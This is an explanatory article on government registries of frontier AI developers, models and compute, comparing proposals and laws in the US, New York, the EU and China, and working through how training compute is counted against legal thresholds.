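# Public registries and ledgers of AI compute, safety obligations and incidents

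## What a public AI registry is and how the idea arose

A public AI registry is an official list on which a government body records the companies, AI models or computing facilities that a rule covers, along with a fixed set of facts about each: who is responsible, how much computing power went into a model, which safety duties apply and what has gone wrong. It is called public because a government body keeps it. Some registries let anyone read their entries, but most of the early proposals for AI would have let only officials see them. A problem with all of them is that a developer can file an entry on time and in the right form without anyone ever finding out whether it is true.

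### Registry, ledger, database, licence

A land register shows how a registry differs from a ledger, a database and a licence. It is a registry because a public office keeps it, the law determines which plots and owners must be on it, and each entry has legal effect. It is also a ledger if the office keeps the old owner's entry when a house changes hands and adds the new one beneath it with a date. A ledger grows only by addition, so even a correction leaves the mistake visible. An estate agent's spreadsheet of the same street is a database. It may be more complete and accurate than the register, but no law obliges anyone to appear in it. A registry normally runs on a database, but the software does not make it official. A building permit is a licence because it allows the owner to build, whereas the register establishes that the plot exists and who is responsible for it.

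*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, property or type of product be known to a government agency to take part legally in a jurisdiction. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who contributed to most of the proposals below, traces the practice to taxation. Early states could not easily tax land that only locals knew how to describe, so officials mapped the plots and attached a name to each. This required people to have fixed names, and the Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames from the fourth century BCE. Following the scholar James Scott, she calls the result "legibility". Today cars carry vehicle identification numbers, and pesticides must be registered with the US Environmental Protection Agency.

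A licensing scheme decides who may engage in an activity before anything reaches the market, whereas a registry collects information and sets no standard to pass. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction and argues for keeping the two separate for AI because nobody yet knows which safety standards would work.

### How the rules count computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimals. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of them. The US Commerce Department, in a proposal printed in the Federal Register (2024), counted the common step of multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. Without such a rule, two honest developers could report figures for the same work that differ by a factor of two. FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while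 FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, and even specialists confuse the two. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the threshold in a California bill as 10^26 operations per second, but the bill's threshold was a total.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, including later training if a rule counts it. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour in post-training, for example by rewarding good answers. When lawmakers first wrote compute into their rules, pre-training took roughly 99 percent of the total. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to rise. A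 rule that leaves out post-training therefore understates training compute by more as post-training's share grows.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union or 10^26 in New York. A computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the size at which Commerce proposed to start collecting information, would take eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 at full speed, or about five weeks at a third of that speed. The thresholds are proxies for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding identifies 10^26 as the point where catastrophic risk begins, and most supporters of the California bill defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. A fixed threshold also becomes a worse proxy over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the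 compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months, so capable models fall below the threshold, while cheaper compute puts a growing number of ordinary models above it.

### What goes into an entry, and what makes it good

Four kinds of entry matter for an AI registry. An identity entry names the developer and the model; McKernon and colleagues would include the legal name, a business registration number, an emergency contact and whether each version of a model is on the market or recalled. A compute entry gives the number of operations used in training, and perhaps the machines used. An obligation entry records a legal duty or a developer's own promise to take a stated safety measure by a stated time, and whether the developer did so. An incident entry records a serious event involving a model. The early proposals dealt almost entirely with identity,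 compute and the results of safety tests. McKernon and colleagues mention an incident database only as a later extension, linked to the registry so that officials could trace each event to a registered model.

Suppose a developer trains two models above the threshold but registers only one, in January, with a compute figure that is a third too low. In June it trains that model further without reporting it, and no official ever reads the entry. The register fails on completeness (everything due is there) because one model is missing, on correctness (the entry is true) because the compute figure is wrong, on timeliness (the entry is current) from June onwards, and on consequence (someone acts on the entry) throughout. These failures are independent, so a regulator could add the missing model and still have the wrong compute figure for the registered one.

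A nominal entry is one that satisfies the duty to file, but nobody has checked whether it is true. It may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell, and a register full of nominal entries looks the same from outside as a verified one.

### The Carnegie proposal

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed the first of these schemes in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They objected that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them about large AI models, and that the companies could only guess about one another.

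Under the plan, each government would set up a registry for models above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above GPT-4. Developers would have to disclose, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, though the model and data files would stay with the company. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties, including at least removal from the registry. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. The proposal contrasted this plan with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database and attached other duties to them.

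They acknowledged that nearly all compliance would come from people who meant no harm, but they argued that part of the value lay in exposing those who did not register. The proposal left much of the work of spotting unlisted models to customers, and a model that a company runs only for itself has none. Customers also can't tell whether the compute figure behind a listing is right, so the ban did far more to make the registry complete than to make it accurate.

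### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

The US government adopted part of the idea within months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. These companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The government could compel these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information on industries that support national defence.

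On 26 January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed making this reporting a standing requirement. Under the draft in the Federal Register, a company would have to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and any cluster it had with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. The rule would cover plans for the next six months as well as work already under way. A company would notify the bureau by email each quarter, receive a list of questions and have 30 days to answer. After filing a report, it would have to confirm each quarter for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report before it could stop. The bureau would treat all of this information as confidential.

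This was a reporting duty more than a registry in the full sense, since no customer would have had to consult the list and nobody could be removed from it. It also shows how a nominal entry comes about. If a filing was incomplete, the bureau would return it and give the company 14 days to resubmit. If a filing was complete but false, the draft gave the bureau only a right to ask clarifying questions and set out no further procedure. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony, but the draft did not specify when anyone would use those powers.

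Commenters asked for different changes to the draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the business lobby, saw no justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The bureau had estimated that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and fifteen companies were above the thresholds. If the estimate was sound and all fifteen had reported, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time, which does not seem heavy for companies of that size. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary route by which company staff and outsiders could report too, which would have let the bureau check the companies' own filings against other sources.

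None of it took effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that month that the new administration planned to review all of its predecessor's AI guidance. The draft rule seems to have gone no further. FR Tracker, a third-party site that follows federal rulemaking, lists it as a proposed rule, and it is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew it.

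### The model-registry report and the 2026 paper

The fullest design for a registry dates from the same month as the Commerce draft. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposed that a developer should register a model before releasing it to the public if it reached 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens (fragments of text or other data) of training material, or 10^12 parameters active while the model runs. For models trained mainly on data from areas such as biology, chemical weapons or cyber-attack, or shown to make such work easier for non-experts, the compute threshold was 10^23 operations. They chose the thresholds to exclude every model released before 2024.

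Much of the report deals with keeping entries current without too much paperwork. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates would put constant pressure on developers and yearly updates would leave entries out of date, so they settled on twice a year. They would also let a developer register a family of related models through its most capable members, with a complete new submission when a later version exceeded those by about 20 percent in size, compute or data. Because this gives developers a reason to put all their models in one family, they proposed that any duty triggered by one member, such as stronger security, should apply to the whole family.

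The proposal asks for reported compute to be within 10 percent of an independent assessment. That tolerance is sensible, but checking it requires an assessor with access to something other than the developer's own figure. The proposal acknowledges that developers have good reasons to avoid reporting, and that a registry may be neither accurate nor useful unless non-compliance is penalized. It therefore includes fines set as a percentage of turnover and a duty on business customers to verify registration.

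Hadfield returned to the scheme in February 2026, after the federal order was gone. She observed that the United States had no AI-specific registration regime, a gap that New York's law on frontier developers has begun to close. She justifies the threshold differently from most. She would set it just beyond the largest known model, because that is where the state stops being able to see what is happening, and she makes no claim about where danger starts. Because customers would have to check that a model is registered, officials who learn of a serious danger could stop the model's lawful commercial use by suspending its registration. For that to work quickly, software might have to confirm a model's status each time a customer sends it a request.

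A registry that can do this is similar to a licensing system. A developer doesn't have to pass a test to register, but losing its registration has much the same effect as losing a licence. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should extend to a company that downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) and uses it only internally. Removal from the registry would be least effective in that case, because the company's copy would keep running.

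### Model, developer, training run or chip

All these schemes depend on first deciding what to register. The Carnegie proposal and the one by McKernon and colleagues would register models. The Commerce draft would have covered training runs and computing clusters. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing about AI regulation in general, think the law should apply to the developer.

They first argue that training compute has failed as a proxy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. The smaller model was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models also improve when they have more computing time to work on a question, which a count of training operations doesn't capture. The count is also hard to define. It is unclear whether it should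 include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or how to treat a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point. If a model above the threshold helps to invent a more efficient design, it is also unclear whether a model built on that design should inherit its status. Each question has several defensible answers, different states may choose different ones, and developers have an incentive to pick whichever keeps them just under the threshold. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would be worse in one respect, because it would reward companies for not looking for that behaviour.

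The other argument is that some risks do not come from any single model. A thief may steal a training method, or an insider may sabotage a company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, may work together as a single system. A registry of models has no natural place to record these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one, though they offer that figure only as an illustration. Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating linked companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice with so few firms at the frontier.

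The argument for focusing on models and training runs is that dangerous capabilities arise in them. Hadfield compares large models to electricity, which governments regulate at the source as well as in each appliance, and stresses that capabilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow. Spending is a poor guide to some of the worst cases. A small laboratory that trains a specialised biological model with 10^23 operations would spend nowhere near $1 billion, yet it would fall within the lower threshold that McKernon and colleagues propose. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is also available to people whose budgets have no bearing on its risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a version of this objection. They write that regulating large developers will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely behind the frontier, and they have no very good answer for the rest.

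Registering training runs can bring models into a registry early. The Commerce draft would have covered a run up to six months before it started, including runs for models that were never released, which a duty to register before release would miss. However, training can be divided into several runs, and the draft's definition covers both pre-training and fine-tuning without specifying whether successive runs on the same model are added together. Hardware is easier to define, since a cluster has an address and an inspector can visit it, but an entry for a cluster shows its capacity rather than how it was used. A newer option is to register AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. In 2026, after a workshop that Hadfield co-hosted that August, AI Frontiers published proposals for identifiers and registration that would let people trace harm by an agent to a responsible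 party, much as claimants use company registers to find out where to send court papers.

The disagreement is narrower for a registry than for regulation in general, because who must register and what each entry describes are separate choices. A developer can be the one that registers and is responsible for the record, with its models, training runs and clusters listed under its name. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a mixed trigger that would cover any developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations, and New York's definition of a large frontier developer combines that threshold with a revenue test. Even their more purely company-based alternative, in which a covered company reports periodically on new capabilities in any of its systems, would fill the registry with facts about models. Basing registration on spending keeps the duty to register from depending on a disputed count of operations.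 But that count would still be needed if entries had to state how much compute a model used, and so would answers to the questions about crashed runs and artificial data.

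## Existing registries: who must enrol and what is recorded

New York's law on frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), creates a list of large developers. The European Union registers individual AI products and, separately, requires notice of the most capable general models. China requires filings for algorithms and chatbots that the public can use. Only the EU notice comes close to requiring a compute figure.

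### New York's list of large frontier developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. She signed the later, controlling version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law sets out the registration duty, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's costs.

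This requirement differs from a licence in that a developer has no test to pass, and section 1428 gives officials no express power to reject a complete statement or to withdraw one later. A developer that operates without a statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, but the section does not provide for switching off its model. Customers do not have to check the list before they buy, whereas Hadfield and her co-authors wanted to use such checks to enforce their registry.

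Whether a company must enrol depends on its model, its revenue and its connection to New York. The amending bill, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, regardless of where the developer has its head office. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

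Suppose a start-up earns $100 million in 2026 and uses investors' money to train a model above the threshold in 2027. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident, but it doesn't have to enrol, so the state could receive an incident report from a developer that isn't on its list. If the start-up earns $600 million in 2027, it must enrol in January 2028. If a large company controls it, the parent's revenue counts and the start-up must enrol from the beginning.

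Some of the Act's wording is unclear. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with that much. A company halfway through its first such run could argue that it is not yet developing a frontier model and may wait. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", a term that the Act never defines. A company facing a penalty would have reason to raise this in court, though a court would probably read the clause sensibly.

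### What a New York entry contains

A disclosure statement must identify the developer and every name under which it does business. It must also give the addresses of the developer's principal place of business and each of its New York offices, and name a first, second and third contact. The first contact is responsible for answering questions from the state.

The remaining field is ownership, and the detail required depends on whether the company is publicly traded. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or has done so at any time in the past five years. If it is publicly traded, the statement need only list holders of 50 percent or more. Most large publicly traded companies have no such owner, so this field will often be blank for them. A private subsidiary of a publicly traded parent seems to fall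 under both rules.

None of these fields describes an AI model, so a developer need not say how many models it has above the threshold, what they are called, when it trained them or how much compute it used. The section requires a new statement when ownership of "the frontier model" changes, even though the old statement never had to mention the model.

The office that runs the register could fill this gap without new legislation, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", in whatever form the office prescribes, and the office can also make rules. It is unclear whether it has used these powers to ask for a compute figure. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and requires a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a report on an AI news site. A guide for companies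 in the National Law Review lists the steps as setting up portal access, confirming that the person filing is authorised to act for the developer, and submitting the required disclosure information. It doesn't mention compute among them.

The same guide advises every developer to write a "coverage memorandum" recording how it classified its models, the computing assumptions behind the classification, its affiliates' revenue, its connections to New York and any exception it relies on. Officials would want to see this document because it explains why a company did or did not enrol, but section 1428 doesn't require anyone to file it. A company that enrols implicitly admits to having passed 10^26 operations, but officials can't tell from the statutory fields whether it exceeded that threshold slightly or by a factor of fifty.

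The same omission means an entry can stay current while the developer trains new models. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information it reported changes materially. Suppose a company registers in January 2027 and trains four more models above the threshold by the end of 2028. If its name, addresses, owners and contacts stay the same, its entry is still correct and up to date under the statute. McKernon and colleagues would require twice-yearly updates and a new submission for a substantially larger model. Section 1428 also sets no fixed deadline for reporting a material change. It doesn't require the office to keep superseded statements visible, so the register need not be a ledger.

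The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without their contact details. This exclusion suggests that it may publish their addresses and owners, although a list of company names alone would also seem to satisfy the wording. Neither the Act nor the state's announcement of the portal identified any registrant. *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that will have to enrol, as does the payments news site The Paypers.

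### Who runs the New York register and who pays

The register belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services. The office also receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from models that developers use internally. Spangler (2026) reported in the Newsday article *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that DIGIT got its first full-time employee on 21 September, about seven weeks before the portal opened. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director. A new research centre at Binghamton University, which began with $55 million in donations and capital, is to evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks.

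The department divides the cost of administering the Act among large developers in "pro rata shares", but the section gives no basis for the division. The department could charge each company equally, by revenue, or by some measure of the work each one causes. This funding is steadier than an annual budget vote, and the office does not have to choose between checking entries and saving taxpayers' money. It may also create some friction, since the companies would be paying for more checks on their own entries.

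It is unclear how much the statements will be checked. A developer that files false information faces the same daily penalty as one that files nothing, until it corrects the statement, but section 1428 sets out no procedure for detecting false statements. Names, addresses and owners are fairly easy to compare with company records, and the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has plenty of practice at that. The statement does not include the facts that are harder to check, above all whether a company crossed the compute threshold.

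### The European Union's product database

The EU AI Act of 2024 has a register for what it calls high-risk AI systems, most of which have little to do with frontier models. These high-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants, marks exams, scores people for credit or helps decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 49, the provider must register itself and the system before putting the system on the market or into service. The European Commission sets up and maintains the register under Article 71.

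An entry contains far more information about the product than a New York entry does. It lists the provider's details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. It also records whether the system is on sale, withdrawn or recalled, and includes the provider's declaration that the system meets the law's requirements. If an outside body certified the system, the provider adds a copy of the certificate. The entry doesn't record compute, but a reader would learn very little from that figure about a tool that ranks job applicants.

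Public authorities must register as users before they deploy such a system and submit a summary of their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Anyone can read most of the database. Systems for biometrics, law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, while those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

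A system used in one of the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow task, such as sorting documents, or merely improves work that a person has already finished. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Article 49(2) of the original Act still required the provider to register an exempted system in the database, stating the condition it relied on and briefly summarising its reasons.

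In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete Article 49(2) to reduce paperwork. This would have saved little work, because providers would still have had to document their judgement and produce the document on request. Losing the registry entries would have mattered more, since an authority cannot request a document about a system it does not know exists. The registration duty appears to have survived the negotiations over Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus. That law postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Registration depends on the same classification, so the database is unlikely to receive many entries before then.

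### The EU notice for models with systemic risk

The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of New York's threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. A start-up that is not on New York's list could therefore still have to notify the European Commission.

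Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. The second often happens first, because companies allocate chips months before a large run and so usually know roughly how much compute they will use. A provider that waited until training finished to count its compute would miss the deadline.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, usually a compute figure or data from which officials could calculate one. The provider may argue at the same time that its model, despite its size, is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. A developer in New York gives its address and owners, whereas one notifying the Commission must show why it is covered, which gives officials a claim they can test even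 though the figure may be wrong.

The public gets much less information than the Commission. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. Article 52 does not specify what the list must record about each model or when it must first appear, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Even a complete list could contain only model names, with the compute figures kept in the Commission's files.

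### China's algorithm and generative AI filings

China has required companies to file algorithms since March 2022. The first rules covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed, for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. These include most services where large numbers of users post, share or chat. Rules from January 2023 extended the requirement to software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video.

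The provider must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of service, the field of application, the algorithm type, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to publish. If the filing is complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a number and publish the entry. Otherwise, it must refuse the filing and explain why. The provider must report changes within ten working days, whereas New York sets no deadline in days. The public can read a short account of what the algorithm does and how it works, but only officials see the self-assessment.

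Rules from August 2023 added a security assessment for public chatbots and other public generative AI services. In practice, companies file separately with a provincial office of the CAC before they launch, a process that works much like licensing although the law calls it a filing. They submit a security self-assessment, information about the training data and how workers labelled it, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Most accounts say officials try out the service before the file goes to Beijing for a final decision.

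Part of the filing has numerical pass marks. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, requires at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors test the model on a sample of 1,000 of those questions, at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

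The CAC counted 302 generative services on its list by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. The total has kept rising. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed needs only a lighter registration with the local office.

Chinese officials test some of what companies submit, so these entries are more substantive than most. But much of the testing checks for content that the state forbids, and a model could pass even if the account of its training data were wholly inaccurate. The test result also applies only to the model as it was that day, and companies update chatbots often. The duty to file does not depend on a compute threshold.

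### California, Illinois and Washington

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and is close to New York's in most respects. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. California also receives incident reports, with a longer deadline, and protects whistleblowers. California has no equivalent of section 1428. Developers publish their documents on their own websites, so anyone who wants a list of covered companies has to compile it from those sites. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and adds independent audits, but it doesn't create a comparable register either.

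The federal government has no such register and has been trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and the law firm Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Act could face a challenge. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the January deadline stands unless a court or Congress intervenes. In September 2026 a White House official still complained to Spangler about a "patchwork of conflicting state laws".

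Bills in Congress take other approaches. One that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in the summer of 2026 would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is closer to registration. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies from deploying advanced models unless they take part. The department would learn who the developers were and a good deal about their models, but the programme's purpose would be testing, and the bill would not create a public list like New York's.

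### The registers compared

| Register | Who enrols | Trigger | Main fields | What the public sees | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | Large frontier developers | Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million, link to New York | Names, addresses, owners, three contacts; the office may add more | List of developers that filed, without contact details | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
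| EU high-risk database, Articles 49 and 71 | Providers; public authorities as users | Sale or use in a listed area, such as hiring or credit | Provider, product, purpose, data and logic, status, conformity documents | Most entries; police, migration and biometric systems are restricted | European Commission; national registers for critical infrastructure |
| EU systemic-risk notice, Article 52 | Providers of general-purpose models | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, reached or foreseen | Evidence that the model meets the condition | List of models, with no set fields | European Commission |
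| China, algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation and content-generating services | Power to influence opinion or mobilise people | Provider, service, algorithm type, self-assessment | Filing number and short description | CAC |
| China, generative AI filing | Providers of generative services | Public launch of a service with that power | Security assessment, training data, keywords, test questions | List of approved services | CAC and its provincial offices |

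### How officials could find a developer that has not enrolled

China has the simplest method of finding unfiled services. A service must display its filing number, or that of the filed model it runs on, so users, rivals and officials can see when the number is missing. Anyone who looks up a number copied from another company can tell that it was copied. The CAC also conducts sweeps, and a campaign that began in April 2025 included unfiled generative services among its targets. The method works only for public services. The generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a very large model for its own use without needing a number.

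The EU relies on some customers to spot unregistered systems. A public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. Private employers and banks have no such duty. If a provider sells an unregistered hiring tool only to private companies, a national authority would probably learn of it from a complaint or an inspection. The entries for self-exempted systems help officials catch providers that wrongly claim an exemption. An official can read the reasons, choose the weakest and ask for the full assessment. A provider that files nothing avoids that scrutiny but risks a penalty for failing to register as well as for the wrong classification.

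The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk without waiting for a notice, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can also demand documents from the provider, including details of the compute used in training. This works well for a famous model whose developer has not disclosed its size. However, someone must first suspect the model, and the experts can only send alerts about models they have heard of.

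New York could begin by checking its list against California's large developers, which would take very little work. California's law uses the same compute threshold and revenue test, and already requires these companies to publish safety frameworks on their websites. DIGIT could collect the frameworks, note which companies have models in use in New York, and ask any that are missing from its list to explain why. It could also use the transparency reports required by New York's own law. Every frontier developer must publish one when it releases a model, whatever its revenue, so a company that publishes a report has effectively identified itself as a frontier developer. Officials would then only have to check the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates, which is much easier to establish than compute. These checks would catch companies that overlooked the duty to register, or hoped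 nobody would notice, while complying with the rest of the law.

Companies that avoid all the rules are harder to find. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, and a report could reveal an unlisted developer, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. Insiders are a better source, and in September 2026 the state attorney general, Letitia James, publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or potentially illegal AI development. Two months later she announced an enforcement unit for AI safety laws, which was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registered companies may also report their rivals, because they may resent a competitor that escapes the paperwork. They could save money too, although the bill is unlikely to matter much to companies of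 this size. If the department splits a fixed cost equally among ten companies and an eleventh joins, each of the ten saves about 9 percent of its bill.

New York may know that a company has to register and still be unable to make it do so. If a foreign developer publishes a model's weights and businesses in Manhattan run copies, the model is operating in New York, so the developer may well have to register. Even if the developer is well known in the industry, it may have no office, staff or bank account in the state, and a daily penalty means little to a company that never intends to pay. The state has said it can act against companies that fail to register, but The Paypers noted that a spokesperson declined to give reporters details of how.

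A developer that uses its model only internally is the most likely to escape notice. For example, a trading firm with more than $500 million in revenue could train a general model above the threshold and use it only on its own trading desks in New York. The law would cover the firm because the model operates in the state. But with no outside users, the firm never "deploys" the model in the legal sense, so it would owe no transparency report, and it would have no customers to notice that its name is missing from the list. Apart from its employees, the people best placed to notice would be those who sold it chips, rented it computing time or supplied its electricity, and section 1428 does not require any of them to tell the state.

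## Counting training compute for a registry entry

Developers, including trading firms that keep their models to themselves, have to calculate whether they have passed 10^26 operations, because no meter on a computing cluster shows the total for a model. They can start from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the chips they used and how long they ran. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models and lets developers choose between them.

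### Counting from the model

In a dense model, every parameter (a learned number inside the model) helps to process every token. Training compute, C, is then roughly

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the way a neural network learns. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the same network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

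Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, P has to be the number of parameters active for each token. For example, pre-training a model with 400 billion active parameters out of two trillion on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Using the total number of parameters instead would give 3.6 × 10^26, five times the correct figure.

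D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. The usual mistake is to count the tokens in the data set instead. One model in the European Commission's worked examples made 164 passes over a data set of 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage. This work takes a larger share of compute as passages get longer and a smaller share as the model gets wider (uses more numbers to represent each token). In a standard dense model 16,384 numbers wide, it adds about 4 percent to the formula's total for passages of 8,192 tokens and about two thirds for passages of 131,072. The Commission's test for ignoring this work compares passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width, so any large model passes easily, even one trained on very long passages.

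Post-training adds more operations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. Suppose the developer generates nine trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, so this stage uses 8 × (4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) = 2.88 × 10^25 operations, which adds 40 percent to the pre-training count. The total is 1.008 × 10^26, just over New York's threshold. If the developer left out the operations used to generate the attempts, it would get 9.36 × 10^25 and conclude that it was below the threshold.

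### Counting from the hardware

The other formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average.

Suppose the same developer used 35,000 chips for 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds, and each chip had a peak of 10^15 operations per second. (The European Commission uses 9.89 × 10^14 for Nvidia's H100.) At full speed the chips could have done 2.52 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation they did 1.008 × 10^26, which matches the count from the model.

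The number of chips and the hours are fairly easy to establish, although a developer may wrongly include spare chips, other jobs on the same cluster or time lost to crashes. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and is often twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a developer trained in 8-bit and measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but then multiplied that utilisation by the 16-bit peak, it would report half the true figure.

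Utilisation causes the most trouble. Monitoring software often displays the share of time in which a chip is doing anything, and that share can be close to 100 percent while the arithmetic runs at 40 percent of peak. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples, which would put this model at 1.26 × 10^26. If the developer uses 35 percent instead of 40, the estimate falls by an eighth to 8.82 × 10^25, below New York's threshold. Any figure under about 39.7 percent would have the same effect.

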